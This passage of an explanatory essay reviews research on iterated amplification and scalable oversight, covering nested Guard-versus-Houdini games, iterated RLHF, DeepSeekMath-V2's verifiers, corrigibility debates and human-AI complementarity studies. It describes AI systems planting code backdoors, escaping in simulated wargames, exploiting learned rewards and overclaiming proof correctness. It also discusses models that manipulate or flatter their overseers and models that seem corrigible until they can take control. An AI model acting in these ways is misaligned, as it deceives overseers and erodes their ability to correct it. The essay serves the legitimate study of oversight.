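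In iterated amplification, X learns partly from answers that an earlier version of X helped to produce, so teacher and student may well be closely enough related for a trait to pass between them this way. The owl experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be when the answers also reflect a person's decisions. But if a trait did pass this way, an overseer who read every answer would find nothing to correct.

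### Chains in which each model oversees a stronger one

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) quantifies a related chain called nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. To measure one step in the chain, the researchers had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini".

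They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. It rates models on the Elo scale, and a gap of 400 points means that people should prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. Engels and colleagues gave each model further Elo ratings for how well it played each role, and fitted lines to show how these ratings rise with general ability. The Guard's chance of winning a game is

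p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_H and E_G are the ratings of Houdini and the Guard. The chance that a whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for all its links. The table gives the estimates for the best number of links when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group to identify the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
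| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that Houdini put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

These are rough estimates. Engels and colleagues measured only single links and calculated the chains from them. Their models covered a range of 274 points, so estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The Houdinis were ordinary models following instructions to misbehave, and nobody trained one model on another's judgements. Under the formula, the chain fails as soon as one link fails, so it matches the no-correction column in the earlier illustration.

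We can still use the formula to test the intuition that small steps are safer. Suppose the gap is 400 points and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The next table shows the chance of success if a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, and if the Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal general ability.

| Links in the chain | Evenly matched | Guard has a 400-point advantage |
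|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

When an overseer and a system of equal ability are evenly matched, taking smaller steps makes overall success less likely. Each step has at best about a 50% chance of succeeding, however small the gap, and every step has to succeed. Dividing the gap helps only if overseeing a system is easier than deceiving an overseer of similar ability, and even then too many steps do harm. Amplification is supposed to provide this advantage by giving the overseer several copies of a model and more time. The induction therefore depends much more on how strong the amplified overseer is than on how small the steps are.

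In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guard's skill rose faster with general ability than Houdini's did, so a wider gap required more links. In Backdoor Code, Houdini's skill rose faster. Stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but these were no harder to detect.

### Repeating reward training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran several rounds of ordinary RLHF, without amplification. In each round, the latest model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a judge chose the better response in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimised against it. The judge was a reward model with 7 billion parameters that stood in for people. The model in training had 410 million parameters, and most of the new reward models had 70 million.

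Repeating the process reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the model's quality collapsed and the judge's score became negative once training had moved the model far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the main versions that restarted from the original model each round kept positive scores at the same distance. The learned reward agreed more closely with the judge in later rounds because the judge had now labelled the kind of outputs that earlier models had used to exploit the learned reward. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every version after the fourth.

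The results depended on what each round kept from earlier rounds. Keeping all the old comparisons and adding the new ones worked best. The safest way to train the model was to restart from the original model each round and train it against the improved reward. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover in the third or fourth. Starting from a point between the old model and the new one gave steady progress on average, but the worst runs did not recover either.

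This suggests keeping the corrections from earlier rounds and discarding the models that needed correcting. Iterated amplification allows this only in part, because even if developers restart X's weights from a clean model every round, the previous X still helps produce the training data.

The judge in this experiment also came from outside the loop and stayed the same throughout, so it could label new mistakes correctly, at least by the experiment's own standard, no matter how bad the model had become. An amplified person judges with the help of the model whose mistakes need correcting, so the correction rate could fall as the model gets worse. Wolf and colleagues show that repetition can reduce errors when the judge is independent, but they don't test a judge who relies on the model.

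### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system whose judge does improve along with the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A program can often check a numerical answer but not an ordinary written proof, and a correct final answer can come from bad reasoning. DeepSeek therefore trained one model, the verifier, to grade proofs, and used its grades as the reward for another model, the generator.

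The loop began with people. DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematical experts to grade a sample of the proofs. A proof got 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict the grade. Its reward for the grade was

1 − |s′ − s|,

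where s′ is the verifier's grade and s is the expert's.

Under this reward, the verifier could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for an invented reason. Experts therefore graded the verifier's analyses as well, and DeepSeek trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the faults the verifier reported were real. After DeepSeek added the meta-verifier's assessment to the reward, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less accurate. These quality scores came from the meta-verifier itself, so they are less independent than the experts' grades.

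The generator had a similar fault at first. It tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes in them. DeepSeek changed the reward so that 76% of it depended on the proof and 24% on an honest and accurate self-assessment, which gave the generator a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. DeepSeek produced them by spending more computation on each proof:

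1. The verifier analyses the proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade pass this check, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets full marks. The system discards the remaining unclear cases or sends them to experts.

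Running the verifier many times produces the labels for training a better verifier. In iterated amplification terms, the repeated runs are the amplification step and training on the labels is the distillation step. The next generator starts from the improved verifier, and a later verifier starts from a model that combines the skills of generator and verifier.

Human labelling shrank as the loop went on. Experts graded the first proofs and the first analyses without help. They then labelled new proofs using faults the verifier had reported, since checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. In the last two iterations, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling completely, and Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed good agreement with experts. The main text of their paper doesn't give the number of iterations or of proofs people graded, so the human share of the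 labels is unknown. The automatic labels also depended on the earlier human ones, because the verifier had learned to grade from them.

Repeated checking works well for finding faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If the verifier detects a fault 10% of the time, at least one of 64 independent analyses will detect it 99.9% of the time. But if the verifier never detects the fault, the procedure gives the proof full marks, and the next verifier learns to accept proofs of this kind. The verifier and generator also share much of their training, so they are more likely to have the same blind spots.

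Experts outside the loop checked the final results and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. In these runs, the system refined many candidate proofs and used 64 analyses to check each one. The proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64, so the verifier's results matched the experts' judgement on these problems. Experts can grade competition proofs reliably, but Shao and colleagues hope to move on to research-level mathematics, where far fewer people could tell whether the verifier had missed an error.

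## What the loop assumes about human judgement

The experts who graded DeepSeek's proofs had an agreed standard to apply. Iterated amplification is meant for questions that often lack one, so the human H has to supply the standard in every round. This works only if five things are true:

1. People judge small questions well enough.
2. They still do so when later rounds bring unfamiliar questions.
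3. Copies of a person don't share errors that a model can exploit.
4. The assistants don't change the values of the person they assist.
5. The answer of an amplified person is the right standard in the first place.

### Small questions

If people judge small questions badly, amplification builds large answers from bad judgements. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, gives four reasons why someone might answer a question about values wrongly. They may be biased, lack specialist knowledge, or be unable to think enough in the time available. The right answer may also depend on the community it concerns.

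Amplification can help with knowledge and thinking time, because copies of the model can look things up and do calculations. It helps less with the other two problems. Irving and Askell illustrate the last one with a trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. In some communities, the accepted rule is to return at least half. Asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return might reveal this rule, but asking how much most trustees *do* return would not. H could therefore get a wrong answer from a well-informed assistant just by wording the subquestion badly.

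AI assistance could reduce a human judge's bias or make it worse, and Irving and Askell describe how each could happen in debate. A judge who is biased but willing to change his mind may reach an unbiased verdict once a debater points out the bias. But a judge who enjoys hearing his prejudices confirmed will reward debaters for confirming them, and training will produce debaters who are good at it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold and worsens those of judges below it, but they describe this as only an intuition.

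Some small questions can't be judged in isolation. In a 2018 critique of amplification, the researcher Stuart Armstrong asks whether an AI system driving someone to an important meeting may run over a pigeon. The answer is different if the pigeon is the last male of its species. A worker who sees only the driving task would need either the full context or instructions that cover every such trade-off. Giving every worker the full context defeats the purpose of dividing the work, and Armstrong thinks writing complete instructions for any complicated task would be as hard as solving alignment.

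### Unfamiliar questions

Armstrong also objects to the idea that a round can "preserve" alignment. He argues that a system is aligned only for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter may serve its users well as long as it can't send messages or stop other people from sending them. If a model behaves well on today's tasks, the next model may behave just as well on them. But developers will give the next model harder tasks and more options, and its predecessor's good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how it will behave then.

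Wei Dai, who questioned Christiano at length about amplification, points out that machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their moral intuitions in a narrow range of situations, and he suspects that their judgements outside that range may be close to random.

He gives the example of a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off. The answer might depend on whether the player saves the game first, whether they ever intend to resume it, or whether identical creatures exist in another copy. Few people would trust their intuitions about such cases. An amplified person could ask many subquestions about the game and still have to decide what matters.

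One researcher replied that people can reason explicitly, notice that a case is strange, and slow down. Another thought instinct was the better safeguard, because it can stop someone from acting on a grand theory of society that requires killing a class of people. Dai came to see intuition and reasoning as checks on each other, but added that both can be wrong in the same direction, and that a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other.

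Irving and Askell are more hopeful because a system doesn't have to answer every question. If people disagree or don't know, the system can usually do nothing and leave the decision to further deliberation. This would protect against many mistakes if the system recognises which questions are unfamiliar and waiting does little harm. In Dai's example, keeping every such game running forever could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Developers in a race would also be under pressure not to wait.

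### Why errors might correct themselves

Christiano doesn't expect people to judge everything correctly. His optimism depends largely on corrigibility. He uses the term broadly to mean that a system helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control. In *Corrigibility*, first posted in June 2017, he argues that a roughly corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible.

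Normally, an agent wants its successors to share its own preferences. If it has learned a slightly distorted version of H's values, it will pass on the distortion, and later systems may add to it. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share H's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows that H would want the approximation to improve, so it will help repair the distortion. Christiano calls the set of systems for which this works a broad basin of attraction. Developers would only have to get a system into the basin, not specify human values exactly.

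Each round of amplification would then have to preserve corrigibility, but not every detail of the system's values. The combined system's values might drift as it became more capable, but it would keep trying to correct the drift as long as the drift wasn't large enough to destroy corrigibility. Christiano says this is why he can treat safety as something a system either has or lacks, instead of worrying about every slight change. In the earlier illustration of accumulating errors, corrigibility would be a reason to expect a high correction rate.

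The argument requires corrigibility to be easy to learn. Christiano thinks it is, because a model doesn't need an accurate picture of a person's values to predict that someone pressing its off button wants it to turn off. He also thinks it is easier to predict whether a plan would mislead someone than to devise the deception, so a model capable enough to deceive H should be able to predict that H would object. More capable models should be better at this prediction.

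A model can predict that the human, H, would object to an action and still take it. Christiano's argument concerns systems that act on what H would approve of now. He agrees that it fails for a system that cooperates only because it judges that it shares H's long-term goals, since a small difference in goals could then lead it to work against H. He also says that learned corrigibility alone can't protect against a model that behaves differently in situations that weren't in its training.

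A participant in a later discussion suspected that there is a broad basin of systems that *seem* corrigible until they can take control, but no such basin of systems that really are corrigible. If developers could measure a model's motives directly, they could push each model towards real corrigibility. Without such a measure, they can only reward behaviour, and a system that merely seems corrigible behaves like one that really is until it can take control. The argument therefore depends on informed oversight, the still unsolved problem of finding out why a model produced an output.

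A group can also lose corrigibility even when every member is corrigible. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes a group that asks "What does the user want?" and receives a representation of the user's values. Someone then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound innocent, but together they lead the group to maximise a fixed and probably imperfect objective, with no reason to let the user correct it. H would have to know enough to avoid this combination. Christiano says that being sensible isn't enough, and that he expects things to go well mainly because he expects researchers to make progress on the theory.

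Armstrong doubts that there is a basin. He thinks each round applies an imperfect local test, and the models take a random walk through the space of possible minds, with no reason to think they will end up somewhere good. Dai pointed out in a comment beneath the critique that it responded to a summary that didn't mention corrigibility. Armstrong remained doubtful after learning of the corrigibility argument because his own attempts to make strong forms of corrigibility work had repeatedly failed. Dai considered corrigibility a promising target but warned that it might turn out to be as hard to learn and as sensitive to error as values are.

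### Combining several decisions

Errors also build up within a round, because amplification combines many decisions. If a task takes ten decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of being harmful, and one harmful decision spoils the result, the task goes wrong 9.6% of the time.

Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several mostly trustworthy agents into a more trustworthy group. Three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they find acceptable, and the group picks one of the proposals with the most votes. If two good copies can always recognise a bad proposal, the group fails only when at least two copies are bad. For a failure rate ε, the probability of this is

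3ε² − 2ε³.

If ε is 1%, this is 0.03%, and the failure rate for the ten-decision task falls from 9.6% to 0.3%. But if the good copies can't tell which proposal is bad, they do no better than choosing at random, and the failure rate per decision stays at 1%.

The good copies also have to agree with one another. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks an answer at random. Three good copies will usually propose three different answers, so there is no majority to choose between them. Agreement is harder on tasks with many steps. Three copies designing a transit system might each start with a different overall plan. If the group adopts one copy's first step and that copy then fails, the others may not know how to continue. The group would have to agree on a plan that any member could carry on.

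The method takes at least three times as many calls, and each copy has less time to think about its own proposal because it also has to criticise the others. Suppose that one capability step adds Δ′ to the system's ability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, and that one reliability step divides the failure rate by R but reduces ability by Δ. Repeating the two can improve both ability and reliability only if

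Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

In the example, the capability step multiplies failures by about 10 and the reliability step divides them by about 33, so about two-thirds of a reliability step offsets one capability step. The system gains ability overall without increasing failures if a full reliability step reduces ability by less than about one and a half times what a capability step adds. Nobody has measured these quantities for people working with AI models.

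Voting also assumes that the members have similar abilities. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could win the discussion, or steer the group towards whichever of two honest proposals has a fault nobody else can see. The calculation also assumes that copies fail independently. Christiano imagines that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to do harm. A group of copies can outvote the one who has this urge. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group, it would persuade every copy that saw it, and there would be no honest majority to outvote them.

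### Restricting what people see

Christiano's plan for security amplification is meant to deal with such shared weaknesses by giving each member of a group only simple pieces of a question. It assumes that attacks, his term for inputs that make a person behave badly, are too complex to fit into those pieces. Repeating the process with groups made of groups might make successful attacks too hard to find.

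To define complexity, Christiano imagines choosing a question at random, using a mixture of sensible strategies. If µ(Q) is the probability of getting question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Christiano defines a question as simpler the more often a random procedure would produce it. Half the time, the procedure picks another question and then takes one of its subquestions. This makes a subquestion simpler than its parent if many different parents could have led to it. "When did this event happen?" could come from thousands of historical questions, so someone who sees it learns little about the original. If each question has 16 subquestions, Christiano calculates that a subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent to be simpler, which means that the most likely parent should have no more than a 1 in 32 chance of being the real one. He says this can't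 be the right definition and hopes for a better one.

Researchers could test whether simple questions are safe. A person who produces one question every 30 seconds during working hours gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need about 50 years to cover 100 million (10⁸) random questions. Christiano thinks that people looking for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which cuts the time to five years at the low end of that range and less than three weeks at the high end. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack on a careful overseer, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

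The procedure Christiano had in mind is called meta-execution. A person receives a message such as "the sentence with this list of words", in which each word is a reference to another copy of that person who has seen the word and can answer questions about it, so nobody looks at the whole input. If some phrase reliably made H behave badly, the group could work out what a sentence containing it meant without anyone reading the phrase. It is harder to see how this would help against a persuasive but false argument, because someone eventually has to decide whether a conclusion follows. Christiano hoped that people could decide this more abstractly, and more safely, than by reading the argument and seeing whether it convinced them. He later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

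Restricting what each person can read makes the group lose some of its members' skills. A bilingual person can translate a French sentence but can't explain how, so the skill can't be divided into simple questions. If nobody may read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the group may not know French at all and have only advice like "consult a dictionary". Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to perhaps the billion most common questions. He suggests that the finished system could learn the lost skills from the outside world, but it would then have to decide when to trust what people tell it.

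Dai asks in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* whether corrigibility could be lost in the same way. The scheme depends on people having a notion of being helpful and keeping the user in control, and on amplification preserving it. People may be no more able to put that notion into words than to explain how they translate. If so, the restrictions that protect the overseer could also remove the corrigibility the overseer was supposed to pass on.

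Even if no individual is fooled, an attacker might write an input that gets the group to run a program none of its members understands. Restricting what each person sees would make such an attack harder to notice. Attackers can already take over computer programs in a similar way, by stringing together pieces of a program's own legitimate code.

### When assistants change the person

The remedies so far treat H as fixed, but H spends many rounds reading summaries, forecasts and explanations from earlier models. Armstrong compares this with a king who learns everything from his ministers. If the ministers coordinate, or just share a bias, the king's decisions are no longer really his own. Honesty isn't enough to prevent this, because a person can be steered by the choice of which true things to mention.

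The loop can produce models that manipulate H without anyone intending it. Suppose H runs several copies of the model on a problem and stops them as soon as one produces a plan he likes. Distillation then favours whatever pleases H fastest. Armstrong thinks a few more rounds could produce models that are extremely good at manipulating H, and that H would have only corrupted tools for detecting this. He says developers could easily patch this fault but doubts they could be sure of finding all the others.

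Dai argues that manipulation has an advantage over defence. A system that manipulates people can easily measure whether they have accepted a belief or started to act in a certain way, so it can learn what works. A system that protects people has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to score that.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot measured a simple loop of this kind in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. They answered "sad" about 53% of the time, which was slightly too often. A neural network trained on their answers said "sad" about 65% of the time. When labels are noisy and biased in one direction, a model can predict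 them better by exaggerating the bias.

New participants then gave their own judgement, saw the network's, and could change their minds, which they did on about a third of the trials where the network disagreed. Their first judgements also shifted, from about 50% "sad" before they worked with the network to about 56% while they worked with it. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no significant shift. In another experiment, which used moving dots, a biased algorithm made people more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate.

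The experiment resembles amplification in that a model learns from people and then influences their judgements. But the participants made split-second perceptual decisions and got no reasons from the network, whereas paid overseers have time to think, can ask for evidence, and may have colleagues who check their work. Overseers also work with their assistants for much longer. The study went from people to a model and back to people only once, so it doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing over further rounds.

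Later work moved from perception to opinions about real life. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. A flattering chatbot left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. People discussing their own conflicts have a stake that paid raters usually lack, but training on their ratings would have rewarded the model that distorted their judgement.

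### Whose judgement should count

If the system can alter the person who scores it, a high score could mean that the system improved or that the person changed. Carroll and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write the reward as R_θ(s, a), where s is the situation, a is the system's action, and θ is the person's current state of mind, including their preferences. The system's actions can change θ as well as s.

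Suppose an overseer scores five transit plans, one per round. If the system leaves her tastes alone, she gives each plan a 6. The system could instead use the first plan to change her tastes, in which case she would give that plan a 5 and each of the other four a 9. She would have given those four only a 3 each under her original tastes, and under her new ones she would give the first plan a 9 too.

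| Whose scores count | Total if the system leaves her alone | Total if it changes her |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer as she is in each round | 30 | 41 |
| The original overseer | 30 | 17 |
| The final overseer | 30 | 45 |

Ordinary training uses the first row, so it rewards the system for changing her. A system that maximises only the current round's score would leave her alone, because 6 is more than 5. One that maximises the total over two rounds would change her, because 14 is more than 12. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon can reduce the incentive to influence people but doesn't always remove it. Flattery, for instance, can raise the score immediately.

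Counting only the original overseer's scores would prevent the manipulation, but also prevent her from learning anything. The same scores could come from someone who came to understand how much traffic noise harms people and now rightly prefers quieter routes, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether she was educated or manipulated. We could instead allow only actions that every version of her would prefer to inaction, but this could rule out nearly everything useful. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

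One way to choose between versions of a person is to ask what she would conclude with unlimited knowledge and time, and without her biases. Philosophers call the end point of this process reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell consider it as a definition of alignment. They doubt that it is well defined for real people, who don't have a perfectly rational self underneath their errors. They also expect people to still disagree after reflection. Even the same person might reach different conclusions if she heard the same arguments in a different order.

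Armstrong thinks amplification would settle such matters by accident. Human values are partly contradictory and partly undefined, and H would resolve the contradictions through whatever choices happened to come up. A value that H forgot to mention at an important moment could disappear. A reader of his critique added that the method could make AI more powerful for any purpose, because it doesn't define what is good.

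This objection applies equally to related methods. RLHF optimises what raters prefer, debate optimises what persuades a judge, and amplification optimises what a person with assistants would say or approve. Each can improve how well a system meets a human standard, but none shows that the standard is right.

Christiano responds by narrowing the goal. On his view, amplification only has to produce a system that is trying to help and remains open to correction. The overseers train the system to be helpful to whoever asks the question, and the system then tries to serve the wishes of its eventual users. He treats what people should want, and how to protect them from pressures that corrupt their values, as separate problems, and he supports further work on them.

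Dai replies that a system that is trying to help can still do damage, by giving people power faster than they can learn to use it or by finding arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. He suggests giving ultimate authority to idealised people, who would reflect in a safe and familiar environment, while the system learns from real people as a practical substitute. Others doubt that people sheltered in this way would understand the situations they were judging. Christiano thinks the idealised people could choose whatever experiences they believed would improve their views.

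Armstrong sees a more modest use for amplification. A person assisted by the tenth model might be better than anyone today at working out what people value, and could stop the loop there and use that ability to solve the problem directly. Human judgement would then need to stay reliable for ten rounds instead of indefinitely.

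## Does AI assistance make human judges more accurate?

The loop can't work over many rounds if a person with AI help judges badly in the first. Researchers can measure the person's accuracy in that round directly, provided they know the right answers and the person doesn't.

### Testing a judge who can't do the task

Ajeya Cotra proposed the usual design, called sandwiching, in 2021. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. At the end, experts grade the results.

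*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses medical advice as an example. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with debunked studies and bad advice from social media. The test is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or textbook. They are like future overseers of a system that knows more than anyone, except that here an expert can catch their mistakes.

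An assisted person's accuracy can be compared with the person's accuracy alone and with the model's. If a person gets 55% of answers right alone, the model gets 70%, and the person gets 65% with the model's help, the help has added ten points to the person's score. But training the next model on the assisted answers would make it less accurate than the current one.

For the loop, then, the score to beat is the model's, and by more than distillation loses.

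### Chat, critiques and debate

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version of sandwiching at Anthropic. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model before choosing an answer. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other group answered reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

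| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A single person using the model scored higher than both baselines, and about ten points higher than the model alone. Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic. Some asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time to see whether the model contradicted itself. For questions about the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

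The test was easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could tell which tactics worked. It was also small, with 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each group because they scored too well alone (84% and 89%). Sandwiching needs people who can't do the task, but removing the strongest ones also makes it harder to notice people whom the model doesn't help.

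Participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, their average confidence went from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy went from 57% to 75%. When the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims that they didn't know enough to check.

A model can also help by criticising an answer that a person has to judge. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that self-critique, in which a model finds flaws in its own kind of output, can help human evaluators. The method could run as a loop in which people train a main model with the help of a critic, and train the critic in the same way.

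OpenAI's CriticGPT (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) looks for bugs in code written by a language model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it could not outperform CriticGPT alone. CriticGPT helped people, but the feedback loop requires people and AI together to outperform the AI alone. A critic that reports more faults also tends to report more that don't exist, so people might still be useful for rejecting false alarms.

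In an early test of debate in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that a single exchange of arguments did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues tried longer debates with people as both debaters and judges, many of them from New York University's debating team. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters had read. The debaters could show the judge short excerpts.

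In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman reports that late in the study, people judging debates were right about 84% of the time. Their accuracy was about ten points lower when they could consult only one adviser, who had to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was right. Debates were also about a third shorter than these consultations, because judges with only one adviser had to ask more questions to be sure they weren't missing something. But after months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer in 6% or 7% of cases.

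These debaters were people, so the study tests whether a judge can use help from someone better informed, not whether a model can provide that help. In a related experiment at Anthropic, two copies of the model Claude 2 each wrote one long argument, and a third copy judged them. The researchers alternated between training the debaters to win and training the judge to pick the right answer. The trained debaters gained about 100 Elo points, enough to beat untrained ones about 64% of the time, and the judge became more accurate even though the dishonest side was also improving. But the judge's absolute accuracy was still not great, and training it required the correct answers.

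*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) concludes from these and later studies, including work from 2024, that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. The judge must also be able to follow the argument. Bowman concedes that his approach fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. Obfuscated arguments make this limit more serious.

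### When the model is already the better judge

When a person and a model together outperform either one alone, researchers call this human-AI complementarity. It requires the two to make different mistakes and some way of telling whose answer to use.

AI assistance does not usually make human judges more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 studies of people working with AI systems. According to Jain and colleagues, the review found that these teams frequently do worse than one of their members alone, and that people find it harder to contribute when the AI system performs better than they do. A gain is more likely when the person performs better, or when the AI system does only part of the task. Much of this research uses weak models and simple predictions, such as whether an offender will reoffend, so its averages may not apply to people overseeing language models.

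Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets complementarity as the aim for AI assistance. It warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation along with the answer might always defer to the assistant, which could defeat the purpose of having a human rater. Jain and colleagues measure this over-reliance by looking only at cases where the assistant is wrong and checking whether people do worse with its help than without it.

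In a fact-checking test, raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the fact-checker's confidence.

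The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences (15% of the total) where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

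Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. Seeing its reasoning and verdict together raised raters' accuracy to 86% on uncertain sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly. On those it had misjudged, they did worse than raters with no help, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

Showing raters only the search results and the quoted evidence worked better. On sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, the raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who see only the evidence have to reach their own verdict, and the evidence may still be useful when the fact-checker has misread it.

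When the raters saw evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% and clearly beat the model alone. But the gain is less certain than it looks. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. The raters who saw evidence also worked later than the unassisted raters in the comparison, and many could have had more practice.

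Unassisted raters improved with practice, judging 82.7% of all the sentences correctly in a later wave of the study, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped raters on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Help designed for a beginner may therefore make the same person less accurate a few weeks later, and in the feedback loop the assistant would be changing too.

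In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect on a wider range of questions, including expert-level science, reading comprehension and spotting deception. They collected answers to 1,886 questions from more than 420 people and from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer 49.9%. Choosing between the two by confidence gave 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance. There was little to gain, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

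The researchers also tried two kinds of help on questions where the model was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People mostly adopted correct suggestions and did not become clearly better at rejecting wrong ones.

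In the second, the model divided each question into about nine subtasks, passed those where it had low confidence to a person, and assembled the final answer. This raised accuracy by 25 points on the story questions but did not raise it on deception. For a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice but none about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people could answer every subtask correctly without helping to detect deception. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the method lowered accuracy by almost 42 points, though these results for individual question types come from small numbers of questions.

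### More right answers, fewer corrections

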